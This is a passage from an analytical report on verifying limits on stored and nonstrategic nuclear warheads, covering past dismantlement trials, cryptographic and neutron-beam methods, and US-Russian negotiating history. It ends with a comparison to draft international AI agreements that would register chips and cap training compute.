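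The Trilateral Initiative did not try to verify warheads. Its working group considered monitoring warheads from the moment crews removed them from their missiles, or confirming that material had come from warheads. It rejected both options because they risked revealing secrets. Under the option it chose, the IAEA would accept classified material without establishing whether it had ever been part of a weapon.

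Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) point out in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that attributes also have to be broad to protect secrets, which makes them easier to fake. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass all three Trilateral tests if it were heavy enough.

The information barrier creates a problem of its own, because both sides have to trust it. The owner of the warhead worries that the device secretly stores data, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to show "pass". The Trilateral experts considered having the IAEA build the equipment and the two governments review it, but a review might have taken 18 months. They preferred to have the governments build several copies, so that the IAEA could take one away to examine and keep the others under seal. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, still described this as an unresolved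 issue at a seminar reported in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). (VCDNP is a disarmament research centre in Vienna.)

### Exercises with mock weapons

Britain and Norway began working on these problems together in 2007, the first time a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them had done so. To avoid spreading secrets, they swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed country, and British staff played inspectors from "Luvania". The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal not used as an explosive in warheads.

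In June 2009 the inspectors followed the bomb through several days of dismantlement at a site in Norway. They used seals, cameras, radiation sweeps and two prototypes of a jointly designed information barrier, which showed a green light if it detected enough cobalt and a red one if not. Both prototypes worked. But Norway and the United Kingdom report in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) that the hosts supplied the equipment used in the dismantlement area and that nobody authenticated it during the exercise. Nobody tried to cheat either, so the exercise showed that the procedures were workable but not whether they would catch a determined cheat.

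A second exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, is more relevant to stored warheads because it involved a storage and receipt building. Norwegians acted as the inspectors. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering information. They did not provide plans of the building or explain how the warhead containers were made.

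*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might remove material, or work out a suitable way to use their radiation detector. They were also unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process. The paper recommends that the two sides agree on detailed procedures well before any visit. It also suggests that they might exchange some secrets about a site's physical protection, and that the host could then change its security arrangements to compensate.

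The two countries also improved the information barrier. In 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams. It could check whether the proportion of plutonium-239 was above an agreed level, but the team was still working out how to interpret its results when inspectors do not know what is in the container.

More countries have since joined this work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes hands-on exercises, the first in 2019, by members of IPNDV, a 25-country partnership on disarmament verification. Participants in IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise* concluded that existing methods should allow several countries to monitor dismantlement together, though "tough challenges remain". VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) reports on a tabletop exercise about verifying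 warheads, in which one issue was how negotiators balance confidence against intrusiveness. These exercises train people and test procedures, but do not show how a government would behave with its own weapons at stake.

### Comparing a stored warhead with a deployed one

Another approach is to compare a warhead with one that inspectors already believe is real, called a template. Hecla and Danagoulian suggest taking the template from a deployed missile, because a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to put fake warheads on them. Their procedure has five steps:

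1. Inspectors arrive unannounced at an ICBM base and choose a warhead from a missile at random.
2. Both sides escort it to the place where the other warheads will be dismantled.
3. The host's technicians take apart the template and a second warhead behind a curtain. They put each plutonium core in a marked, opaque box and the remaining parts in an unmarked box.
4. Inspectors use a Geiger counter to check that the unmarked box contains nothing radioactive.
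5. They send a beam of neutrons through each marked box and compare the results.

This method would work best for warhead types that are also deployed on missiles. By the estimates given earlier, Russia keeps all its nonstrategic warheads in storage, so inspectors could not take a template for them from a deployed weapon.

The beam can identify materials because each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at particular energies. Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so their arrival times indicate which energies are missing. But a full set of readings would reveal a lot about the core, including its shape. Hecla and Danagoulian therefore borrow an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

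Their version uses a mask that the host makes and keeps in a closed box. Suppose the core is a hollow sphere with outer radius r₀ and inner radius r₁. A neutron that crosses it at a height y from the centre, where y is less than r₁, passes through this much plutonium:

2(√(r₀² − y²) − √(r₁² − y²)).

At that height, the thickness of the mask is a fixed length D minus this amount, so the neutron always passes through a total of D. The core and mask together give the same readings as a flat plate, so inspectors cannot work out the shape of either. If the second core differs from the template, its readings with the same mask will differ too. In computer simulations, 100,000 neutrons were enough to detect a core made of reactor-grade plutonium with very high confidence.

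*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a laboratory test of a simpler version. The researchers replaced the shaped mask with a filter of metal plates, whose composition the inspectors would not know, and used molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium. Each measurement took about five minutes. The system rejected cylinders with the wrong mixture of metals and accepted a genuine copy. It could not distinguish a box-shaped fake from the real cylinder when the beam hit them head-on, but it could when the researchers turned both objects by 45 or 90 degrees.

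These tests still relied on digital electronics, which can contain millions of parts too small for X-rays to show. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit built without digital chips or software. It has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, which either side can X-ray or take apart. The circuit counts neutrons only in two short periods, one when uranium-235 absorbs many of them and one when it does not. Inspectors see the two counts and divide the first by the second.

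The team tried this on a thin foil of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the real weapon, and a plate of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The ratio was 0.372 for the foil and 0.482 for the plate. The difference was about six times the statistical uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment showed that a simple circuit can tell two materials apart while giving inspectors very little information. It did not test plutonium, a complete warhead or a fake with a different shape. The neutron source was unsteady on some days, and the main result uses only data from the steadier days.

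Kowitt and colleagues also describe a way for the host to check equipment that the inspectors supply. The inspectors provide several copies, and the host picks all but two to take apart. If the inspectors have tampered with two of ten copies, the chance that the host leaves exactly those two intact is one in 45.

### Sealed declarations

Cryptography could also let a country declare all its warheads without publishing the list. In 2005 a report by the US National Academies suggested that each side give the other an encoded declaration and reveal parts of it over time. In 2025 Perry and Zhukov published a system that extends this idea to track each warhead through its life.

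Both countries already keep databases of their warheads. For each record, the owner would compute a code from the record and a secret random number and give the code to the other side. The code would reveal nothing about the warhead, but if the owner later changed the record, it would no longer match the code. When the warhead moved, the owner would issue a new code linked to the old one, creating what Perry and Zhukov call a "warhead passport". A zero-knowledge proof would show that the move followed the treaty's rules, for example that the warhead did not go to a forbidden location.

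The other side could then challenge the owner to reveal selected records and compare them with its own intelligence. Because each government may distrust the other's encryption standards, the system combines American and Russian ones and remains secure as long as one of them is sound. Researchers showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023, and the published version includes working code.

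This would stop a country from rewriting its declaration after learning what the other side knows, but it would not prove that the declaration was complete. Perry and Zhukov argue that countries have good reasons to keep accurate records, since a lost warhead could be stolen and foreign intelligence might notice false accounts. Their argument is reasonable for the main database, but a government could leave 50 warheads out from the start and track them on a separate list. A challenge would not reveal those warheads because it only covers records in the declaration.

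### Secrecy around storage sites

Governments also had reasons to keep inspectors out that had little to do with warhead design. According to Fetter and colleagues, the US Navy opposed any system that would let Soviet officials inspect its ships or reveal to the public which ones carried nuclear weapons. Such weapons were a sensitive issue in many foreign ports, so the Navy refused to say whether a ship had them. The Soviet weapons establishment was also reluctant. Cochran heard that Mikhail Gorbachev had ordered the warhead for the Slava test even though the head of a weapons laboratory strenuously objected.

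A list of storage sites and their contents could help an attacker choose targets or a thief plan a robbery. Baker notes that the two countries agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so some of this secrecy was negotiable. But a storage inspection would reveal more than a site's location, because inspectors would see the guards, doors and containers.

Inspections would also disrupt work. A 1997 American government study found that dismantlement at the Pantex plant shared space with other activities and that several warheads could be in pieces at the same time. For safety, some work areas could hold only eight operators and eight observers. According to the study, a separate dismantlement plant would make monitoring much easier.

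### Was verification the real barrier?

Perry and Zhukov think governments have not agreed to broader limits mainly because they could not verify warheads without exposing secrets. The trials partly support this. Field Test 34 showed a severe conflict between accuracy and secrecy, and the Trilateral experts avoided warheads for much the same reason. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no country has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a nuclear weapon.

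But the American position on verification changed with the administration. According to Cochran, officials told the Senate during hearings on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles that nobody could verify warhead dismantlement. The Clinton administration decided that it was possible and began joint research with Russia. The US government had also discouraged Cochran's team from going to the Black Sea, because it feared the Soviet Union would ask for a similar visit to an American warhead. This suggests that the lack of a good method was not the government's main concern.

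Cochran suggested to Colin Powell, then the top American military officer, that both countries move their short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships to storage on land. In December 1989 Powell objected that this did not suit the Navy's procedures, that reloading the ships in a crisis could send the wrong signal, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, both governments announced they would do it anyway, without a treaty or inspections. The episode shows that verification was not essential once both governments wanted the result, although unilateral promises are easier to make than binding commitments.

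The Moscow Treaty is stronger evidence that verification problems were not the only reason for leaving out stored warheads, because it had no verification rules for deployed warheads either. The Bush administration also refused to store removed warheads at an agreed distance from their missiles, even though such a rule would not have required anyone to measure a warhead.

The Trilateral Initiative also ended for political reasons. The working group found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from monitoring the material. But the United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores while Russia wanted to melt its own into two-kilogram balls, and Russia's representative could not get permission to negotiate an agreement. Shea writes that new governments in both countries decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away".

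Verification was therefore a barrier to a complete count of warheads, and still is, mainly because of undeclared sites. But it is a much weaker explanation for the lack of partial limits. With about 1,800 deployed warheads on each side, 50 hidden ones would make little military difference, so the two countries could have accepted some uncertainty about stored warheads. The American wish to keep a reserve probably mattered more than verification in 2002, when Russia was asking for limits on stored warheads. Russian secrecy would have become a larger obstacle if the United States had agreed and then asked to see inside the bunkers.

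## Proposals to limit every warhead, stored and nonstrategic included

American and Russian leaders have discussed limits on stored or nonstrategic warheads several times since 1997 but have not agreed on any. They came closest in October 2020, when both governments offered to freeze their total number of warheads for a year. The talks failed because the United States wanted each side to declare its total and let the other check it, and Russia refused. Outside experts have proposed a single ceiling on all warheads, which would trade the American lead in stored strategic warheads for the Russian lead in nonstrategic ones. By current estimates, a ceiling of 2,500 would require the United States to dismantle 1,200 warheads and Russia 1,900.

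### The Helsinki framework of 1997

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a third START treaty in Helsinki in March 1997. Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997) sets out the terms, which would limit each side to 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. The treaty would also include measures to make warhead inventories more transparent and to destroy warheads, partly to prevent "a rapid increase in the number of warheads". Neither START I nor START II required parties to destroy warheads.

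The statement limits "strategic nuclear warheads" without saying whether they have to be deployed. The Arms Control Association read it at the time as a limit on deployed warheads, 1,000 below the START II level. That reading is almost certainly right, because a limit of 2,500 on all strategic warheads would have left little room for the Pentagon's planned hedge of about 2,400. The two sides would therefore have declared their stored warheads and destroyed some of them, but the statement did not specify how many to destroy or how to verify it.

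Russia would probably have gained more from the limit, since it worried about how many weapons START II would leave on each side and wanted to stop the United States from redeploying warheads. The United States would have gained information that Moscow did not publish about its stockpile. Experts were to explore nonstrategic weapons as a "separate issue", with no promise of a limit.

One provision would have increased the number of stored warheads in the meantime. The presidents gave themselves until the end of 2007 to destroy the missiles that START II would eliminate, but agreed to deactivate them by the end of 2003, for example by removing their warheads.

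Talks on START III were to begin once START II entered into force, but the Arms Control Association notes that START II never did. The two governments never had to decide what an inventory should list or what counted as destroying a warhead.

### The Senate's demand in 2010

New START left out nonstrategic weapons, and several senators objected. In the debate, Senator George LeMieux proposed that the United States and Russia negotiate a treaty on them within a year, according to the Congressional Record. A supporter of New START had answered a similar amendment by warning that Russia would not discuss these weapons at all if the Senate sent the treaty back for renegotiation (Congressional Record, 19 December 2010).

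Three days later the Senate approved New START with a condition close to what LeMieux wanted. The *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010) required President Obama to certify that the United States would seek talks within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The talks would address "the disparity" between the U.S. and Russian nonstrategic stockpiles and reduce these weapons "in a verifiable manner". The president also had to report every year on why there was still no agreement.

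The condition set no numerical limit and no method of verification. The senators acknowledged that the United States had trouble establishing how many such weapons Russia had. They offered Russia little in return. The talks could not cover missile defences, and the condition did not mention the American reserve of strategic warheads. In the same resolution, the Senate committed the country to maintaining the factories it would need to hedge against "international developments or technical problems".

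Acton et al. explain in a Carnegie Endowment report that Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker and keeps a much larger nonstrategic arsenal to compensate. Russia also believes that American missile defences and precision weapons threaten its strategic forces. In a negotiation limited to nonstrategic weapons, Russia would have been asked to give up its advantage while the United States kept its own, and no agreement followed.

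### The freeze that both sides offered in 2020

New START was due to expire in February 2021 unless both presidents extended it. In December 2019, Putin offered to extend it for five years without conditions. The American negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, at first suggested that the United States would not agree to an extension unless China joined the talks. By August 2020 he had dropped this demand and wanted a political agreement on the framework of a new treaty that would count all warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Talks* (2020). If Russia refused, he said, the United States would let New START lapse and promptly add warheads from its reserve to its strategic forces.

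In October the United States reduced its demand to a one-year extension and a one-year freeze on all warheads. Billingslea announced that the two presidents had agreed "in principle". Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov called reports of a quick deal "an illusion" and said the freeze was unacceptable. On 16 October Putin offered a one-year extension with no freeze, and US national security adviser Robert O'Brien dismissed the offer as a "non-starter".

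Four days later Russia changed its position. Interfax's *Russia agrees to mutually freeze number of nuclear warheads with U.S* reports that the Foreign Ministry was ready to make a political commitment to freeze existing arsenals for a year if the United States added no conditions.

The American plan required each side to declare its total number of warheads, deployed and stored, for weapons of every range, according to an American official cited in *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election* (Reif and Bugos, 2020). Monitors would eventually stand outside the plants that made warheads. Billingslea told Schifrin in *U.S., Russia close to a deal on nuclear arms control* that the monitors would check that a country was not producing more warheads than it brought in for dismantlement.

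This method would show whether a stockpile was growing without establishing its size. Suppose 60 warheads leave a plant in a year and 60 arrive to be taken apart. The total has not changed, whether the country has 3,000 warheads or 6,000, and nobody has to enter a storage bunker. Warheads that arrive for repair and leave again would have to be tracked separately, and a secret plant would defeat the method. The declared totals would need some other check.

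The two governments gave different accounts of why they failed to agree. Billingslea (2020), in *Arms Control and the New START Treaty*, said a freeze had to define a warhead and set how many each side could have. He said the United States had proposed terms for both and Russia had not replied. He called a freeze without definitions, data or a plan for verification a "fake freeze".

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, objected to the inspections. *New START Deal to Wait for Biden* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) quotes him as saying that Washington wanted Russia to recount its warheads, sort them into categories and "immediately establish control" over the plants. American inspectors had been stationed outside Russian military plants in the 1990s, and he said there would be "no coming back to this system". The American official had said that monitoring could start later, as long as Russia agreed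 to discuss how it would work. Either Lavrov exaggerated the demand or the Americans were asking for more in private.

Ryabkov argued that Russia had already made two concessions, a shorter extension and a freeze, and that the United States should drop verification in exchange. By December the two negotiators were arguing over who had refused to talk. The Arms Control Association's *No Deal Yet as New START Expiration Nears* reports that Billingslea counted five American offers to meet, while Ryabkov said Russia had proposed a deal 25 times.

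Billingslea said Putin's acceptance of a cap on all warheads should be the minimum for any later agreement. Russia had changed its position by agreeing in principle that a promise could cover stored and nonstrategic weapons. But without a declared number, neither side could have shown that the other had broken the promise.

The freeze might not have changed much. It would have helped the United States mainly by stopping the growth in Russian nonstrategic weapons Billingslea described, but the large increase Strategic Command predicted that year has not happened. The American stockpile was also fairly level. In early 2021 President Joe Biden and Putin extended New START for five years without a freeze.

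### One ceiling and a free choice of weapons

Stanford FSI's *Nuclear policy* calls a single limit on all American and Russian warheads the "logical next step", but leaves retired warheads for a separate arrangement. Barry Blechman argued for such a limit in an article for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, soon after New START took effect. He wrote that Russia's short-range weapons worried American allies, while America's stored long-range warheads worried Russia. Under one limit covering both, each side could give up some of the weapons that worried the other.

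The ceiling on all warheads would need to include a smaller limit on deployed strategic warheads. Otherwise a country could put its whole permitted stockpile on missiles, as the owner of the hypothetical arsenal in the first section could.

The table shows how the trade might work with illustrative limits of 2,500 warheads in total and 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The current figures are the independent estimates for early 2026, which count each weapon at a bomber base as deployed. The table treats the whole American reserve as strategic, which is close enough for this purpose.

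| Warheads | US now | US after | Russia now | Russia after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic | 1,670 | 1,550 | 1,796 | 1,550 |
| Stored strategic | 1,930 | 850 | 810 | 200 |
| Nonstrategic | 100 | 100 | 1,794 | 750 |
| **Total** | **3,700** | **2,500** | **4,400** | **2,500** |
| **To dismantle** | | **1,200** | | **1,900** |

In this version the United States reduces its stored warheads by 1,080 and Russia reduces its nonstrategic ones by 1,044, so the central trade is nearly even. Russia also gives up 610 stored strategic warheads, but only because it chose to keep 750 nonstrategic ones. It could instead keep 850 stored strategic warheads and 100 nonstrategic ones, as the United States does.

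Russia would have to dismantle 700 more warheads than the United States because it starts with 700 more. The difference would be the same under any equal ceiling that required both countries to make cuts. If Strategic Command's estimate of about 4,600 Russian warheads is right, Russia would have to dismantle 2,100. Russian negotiators could fairly ask for something in return.

Russia would face a smaller American capacity to upload warheads. Today the United States could in theory deploy 3,600 strategic warheads and Russia 2,606, a difference of 994. Under the mix in the table, those totals would fall to 2,400 and 1,750, a difference of 650. Russia could remove the difference by keeping fewer nonstrategic weapons.

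This freedom to choose might not satisfy America's European allies. Russia could keep all 1,794 of its nonstrategic warheads if it accepted having only 706 strategic ones. That is unlikely, since Russia relies on its strategic forces to deter the United States, but allies who wanted a guarantee would need a separate limit on nonstrategic warheads within the overall ceiling.

The United States could meet the ceiling in a day by moving 1,200 warheads to the retired list, so a treaty would need a deadline for dismantling them. The United States dismantled 69 warheads in 2023. At that rate, the extra 1,200 would take about 17 years, although it worked much faster in the 1990s. Russia would need between 10 and 38 years to dismantle its 1,900 at its estimated current rate. Neither estimate includes the time needed to dismantle warheads that are already retired.

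Inspectors could check deployed warheads much as they did under New START. For the rest, they would have to visit declared storage sites and watch dismantlement, and they would still face the problem of undeclared sites described in the previous section. Uncertainty about how many warheads Russia has at the start makes this harder. Perry and Zhukov cite an American government estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 Russian nonstrategic warheads. Inspectors could watch Russia dismantle 1,900 warheads and still not know, to within several hundred, how many it had left.

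### What Washington has asked for since New START expired

The United States has again called for an agreement that covers all Russian weapons, but it has not proposed a number or a counting rule. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, told the Conference on Disarmament that a new agreement had to take account of every Russian nuclear weapon, including new types such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, and of China's growing stockpile. He wanted it to be "verifiable" and "enforceable" but did not explain how. He also kept open the option of expanding American forces with stored warheads, which a single ceiling would restrict.

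DiNanno complained that New START covered almost all of America's deployed forces but "only a fraction of Russia's much larger stockpile". This compares America's deployed weapons with all of Russia's weapons. By the estimates above, the deployed strategic warheads that New START limited make up 45 percent of the American stockpile and 41 percent of the Russian one.

Billingslea had made a similar comparison on American television in 2020, saying that the treaty constrained 90 to 92 percent of the American arsenal and at most 45 percent of Russia's. The American figure makes sense only if it includes strategic warheads in storage, which New START did not limit. Counting stored strategic warheads for both countries gives about 97 percent for the United States and 59 percent for Russia. Their nonstrategic arsenals do differ considerably in size, but both officials overstated how unequally New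 START treated the two countries.

The administration has also been unclear about whether it would accept a deal with Russia alone. Trump said in January that he would, according to Liang. In February Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). After their meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of exploring reductions with Russia and China. The day after the meeting, Ryabkov told Russian reporters that there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States or among all three countries, Kommersant reports.

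### Russian and Chinese conditions

Russia has long tied cuts in nuclear weapons to limits on missile defence. In 1997 Clinton and Yeltsin described the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences, as fundamental to further reductions. The United States left that treaty in 2002. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Ryabkov complained in 2023 that Washington picks the issues it cares about and ignores those that matter to Russia. In 2020 he had listed American weapons in space, as well as missile defences, among Russia's concerns.

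The concern has some basis, because a missile defence becomes more valuable as the force it faces gets smaller. A system that could stop 100 warheads would stop less than 7 percent of 1,550, but 20 percent of the 500 that might survive a first strike. A ceiling on all warheads would also remove the reserve a country might use to compensate.

One reply is to negotiate over missile defence as well. The Federation suggests that the United States could give up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with weapons in space, in exchange for concessions from China. The same offer might interest Russia. But in 2010 the Senate declared that further limits on missile defences were not in the national interest, and a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators present.

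Russia also wants Britain and France to take part. When it proposed this in 2020, the United States refused while insisting that China join. The effect would depend on the counting rule. Britain and France would not have to cut anything if each had its own ceiling of 2,500, but if the treaty added their warheads to the American total, the United States would have to dismantle more of its own to make room. Kimball's proposed freeze avoids this problem by letting all five countries keep what they have.

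China has refused to join any negotiation on numbers. Its ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said in February that the United States and Russia had to make cuts first. When asked in 2020 whether China would join if the two countries made cuts, Fu Cong, then the Chinese Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, called American reductions "a big 'if'".

A shared ceiling of 2,500 warheads would not limit China for many years. China has more than 600, and even the American forecast of 1,500 by 2035 is well below the ceiling. China would give up the secrecy that helps protect its smaller force, and the United States would not get the restraint it wants. Slowing China's build-up would require either a lower ceiling for China, which Beijing would probably see as unequal, or an agreement on the rate of growth.

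The Council on Foreign Relations warns that insisting on China's participation could be a "poison pill" for a deal with Russia, and reports that some experts prefer separate talks with each country. But Billingslea said that any future treaty without China would be a "complete failure". Separate talks look more promising, since Russia and the United States have most of the stored warheads. However, the United States would be unlikely to accept a low ceiling with Russia while China's arsenal kept growing.

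### The loss of the hedge and weak verification

A single ceiling would stop American planners from cutting deployed forces while keeping the removed warheads. In the example, the reserve falls from 1,930 to 850, which should still be enough to replace several hundred warheads if one type failed, provided the government kept the right types. But it would leave fewer for matching a Russian or Chinese build-up. The plants that the Senate wanted to maintain could make up for some of the loss, but only years later.

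Billingslea called an agreement with Russia that the United States cannot verify "a folly". Reif and Bugos point out that the two countries have made political commitments before without strict verification. The main precedent is from 1991 and 1992, when Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to withdraw or eliminate many of their nonstrategic weapons.

DiNanno cites the same promises as a warning, because in his view the United States kept them and Russia did not. He said Russia had expanded its shorter-range systems rather than removing or destroying them. Published estimates do not fit this claim very well. Blechman thought Russia might have as many as 4,000 tactical weapons, while the current estimate is under 1,800, though better information may explain part of the difference. Nobody outside Russia can settle the question, because the promises did not include declarations or inspections.

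A hidden strategic warhead is also less useful than a hidden nonstrategic one. It has to be carried by a long-range missile or bomber, and those are fairly easy to count. Most of Russia's shorter-range launchers can also fire conventional weapons, so Russia could use launchers it already operates legally to fire a secret stock of nonstrategic warheads. Weak verification is therefore a stronger objection to limiting nonstrategic weapons than to limiting the strategic reserve.

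### Declaring totals without a limit

The two countries could start by telling each other how many warheads they have, without promising to reduce them. The Helsinki statement proposed similar openness about warhead stocks, and in 2010 the Senate urged the president to seek "cooperative measures" to account for nonstrategic weapons. A useful declaration would give separate totals for deployed, stored and retired warheads, and for strategic and nonstrategic ones.

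Declarations would reduce the uncertainty in outside estimates of Russia's arsenal, which now depend partly on what American officials choose to publish. They would also provide a starting point for a later ceiling. The United States would reveal less new information than Russia, because it has already published its totals for every year up to 2023. It could make the exchange fairer by saying which missiles its stored warheads fit, so that Russia could judge how many might return to service.

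A country could still lie about its total, but the sealed declarations described in the previous section would stop it from changing its figures later. Russia has resisted even declarations. Its 2020 offer excluded them, along with data exchanges and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden*.

### Checking launchers from a distance

Because inspectors are unlikely to return soon, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists and Igor Morić of Princeton University have suggested that countries verify limits with "cooperative technical means". Each side would use its own or commercial satellites to count the other's fixed and mobile launchers, including those on submarines, and to track the number and location of the other's heavy bombers. START I's rule on opening garage roofs for satellites was a simple form of this cooperation.

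The method suits limits like New START's 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers. It would not show how many warheads a missile carries or how many are in a bunker, so it could not verify a ceiling on all warheads. It would not work for nonstrategic weapons either, because a photograph of a launcher that can fire both nuclear and conventional missiles does not show whether it has nuclear warheads.

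A remotely monitored treaty could limit the use of stored strategic warheads by counting every missile and bomber at its full capacity, as Russia reportedly proposed in 2002. The United States rejected that rule then and would probably object to it again.

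## Draft AI agreements: counting running clusters or every chip

No international agreement limits AI chips yet, but several groups have published proposals. Most would restrict how owners use their chips and require a register of the chips' locations, but not cap how many a country can hold. A full draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covers almost every AI chip, running or idle. Its limit on training is so low that 100 hidden chips could reach it in four months. Proposals with higher limits could leave many more chips uncounted.

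AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do 989 trillion half-precision operations a second. Companies install thousands of chips in data centres and link them into clusters that can work on a single task. In a training run, a cluster adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of operations in the run. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The same chips can later run the finished model for users, which developers call inference.

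### What idle chips do to each kind of limit

An agreement could limit the computing operations in any one training run, the number of chips running, or the number of chips a party holds.

Idle chips perform no operations, so a limit on training runs would not cover them. A limit on chips in operation would count them only once someone switched them on, much as New START counted a warhead only once a crew put it on a missile. A limit on all chips held would count idle and running chips alike.

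Suppose a country has 1,000 H100s, 400 running and 600 in a warehouse. The table shows what happens if it installs the stored chips or destroys them. The last row assumes that each running chip averages 989 trillion operations a second.

| | At the start | After installing the 600 stored chips | After destroying them instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in operation | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| All chips held | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
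| Days needed for a run of 10²⁴ operations | 29 | 12 | 29 |

The first two rows follow the same pattern as the warheads in the invented arsenal. Installing the stored chips changes only the number in operation, and destroying them changes only the total. Neither change would affect compliance with a limit on training runs. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the country would be within it in all three columns until it did a larger run, but with the stored chips installed it could finish that run in less than half the time.

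### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The institute is an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. In the draft it published in November 2025, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A technical body keeps track of chips, and either country can veto its decisions.

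The rules on chips apply to any set with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. Chips form a set if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections to each other or work together on a task. Every set above this threshold has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. The definition does not depend on whether the chips are on, so three H100 servers in the same building, with eight chips each, exceed the threshold even if they are still in their boxes.

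Several other provisions deal with chips that are not running:

- **Register.** Within 120 days, each party lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in these sets. It updates the list at least every 90 days.
- **Transfers.** A party gives 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, waits for approval and lets inspectors watch.
- **Surplus and broken chips.** These count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips unsupervised or sell the parts without permission.
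- **Chips that inspectors cannot check.** If the technical body cannot tell whether a facility is using its chips for something forbidden, the owner has to switch them off. Inspectors or approved equipment then confirm continuously that they stay off.
- **New chips.** Monitors follow each new chip from the factory until its owner installs it in a declared facility. The two governments can also cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

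The draft counts even a broken chip until it no longer exists. This is stricter than the American rule for warheads, which leave the official stockpile when they are retired, before they are dismantled. Scher and colleagues worry that someone could repair discarded chips and use them in secret, and they suggest that governments buy broken ones at a reduced price.

The institute's draft does not limit how many chips a country can hold, but idle chips must be declared and kept where inspectors can see them. START I similarly set no limit on the number of spare silo missiles but had strict rules on where they could be. The draft's chip register mainly supports its limit on training, since inspectors can only check the use of chips they know about.

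Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy their chips, which would greatly lengthen the time a country needed for a breakout. They concluded this was not clearly worth losing all the permitted uses of AI.

The draft deals with breakout partly through its withdrawal rules. A party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its covered chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country or make them permanently unusable. This goes well beyond the strategic arms treaties, which let a departing country keep its stored warheads and load them. But it relies on the country cooperating when it has the least reason to. The draft's commentary acknowledges this problem, citing North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also mentions stronger measures, such as off-switches that each side could use on the other's clusters, or keeping important chips in third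 countries.

### Why the line is at 16

The number 16 is based on how long a cluster would take to reach the two training limits. This table adapts the draft's figures, which assume that chips do eight-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, or the same 989 trillion operations a second per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected registration |
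|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the lower limit, where monitoring begins, in about a week. Reaching the higher limit, where the ban begins, would take two years, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A lower chip threshold would catch more potential violations, but small clusters are harder to find. The draft allows the technical body to change the threshold, and its commentary mentions eight chips as a possibility.

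The last column does not match the draft's deadline. The treaty text gives parties 120 days to find and consolidate every set above 16, while the accompanying plan allows two years for sets between 16 and 100. The longer period seems more realistic.

A country could also try to stay under the threshold by spreading chips out, for example by putting 1,000 idle chips in 67 buildings with no more than 15 in each. The draft forbids splitting up clusters for this purpose and rotating small sets between sites, but inspectors would have trouble detecting either unless they already knew the chips existed. The draft also bans research on training models across many small sites, to make scattered chips less useful.

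It restricts research on more efficient training for a related reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now 16 chips could do what would take 144 today, so the threshold would have to keep falling.

### Baker's list of permitted sites

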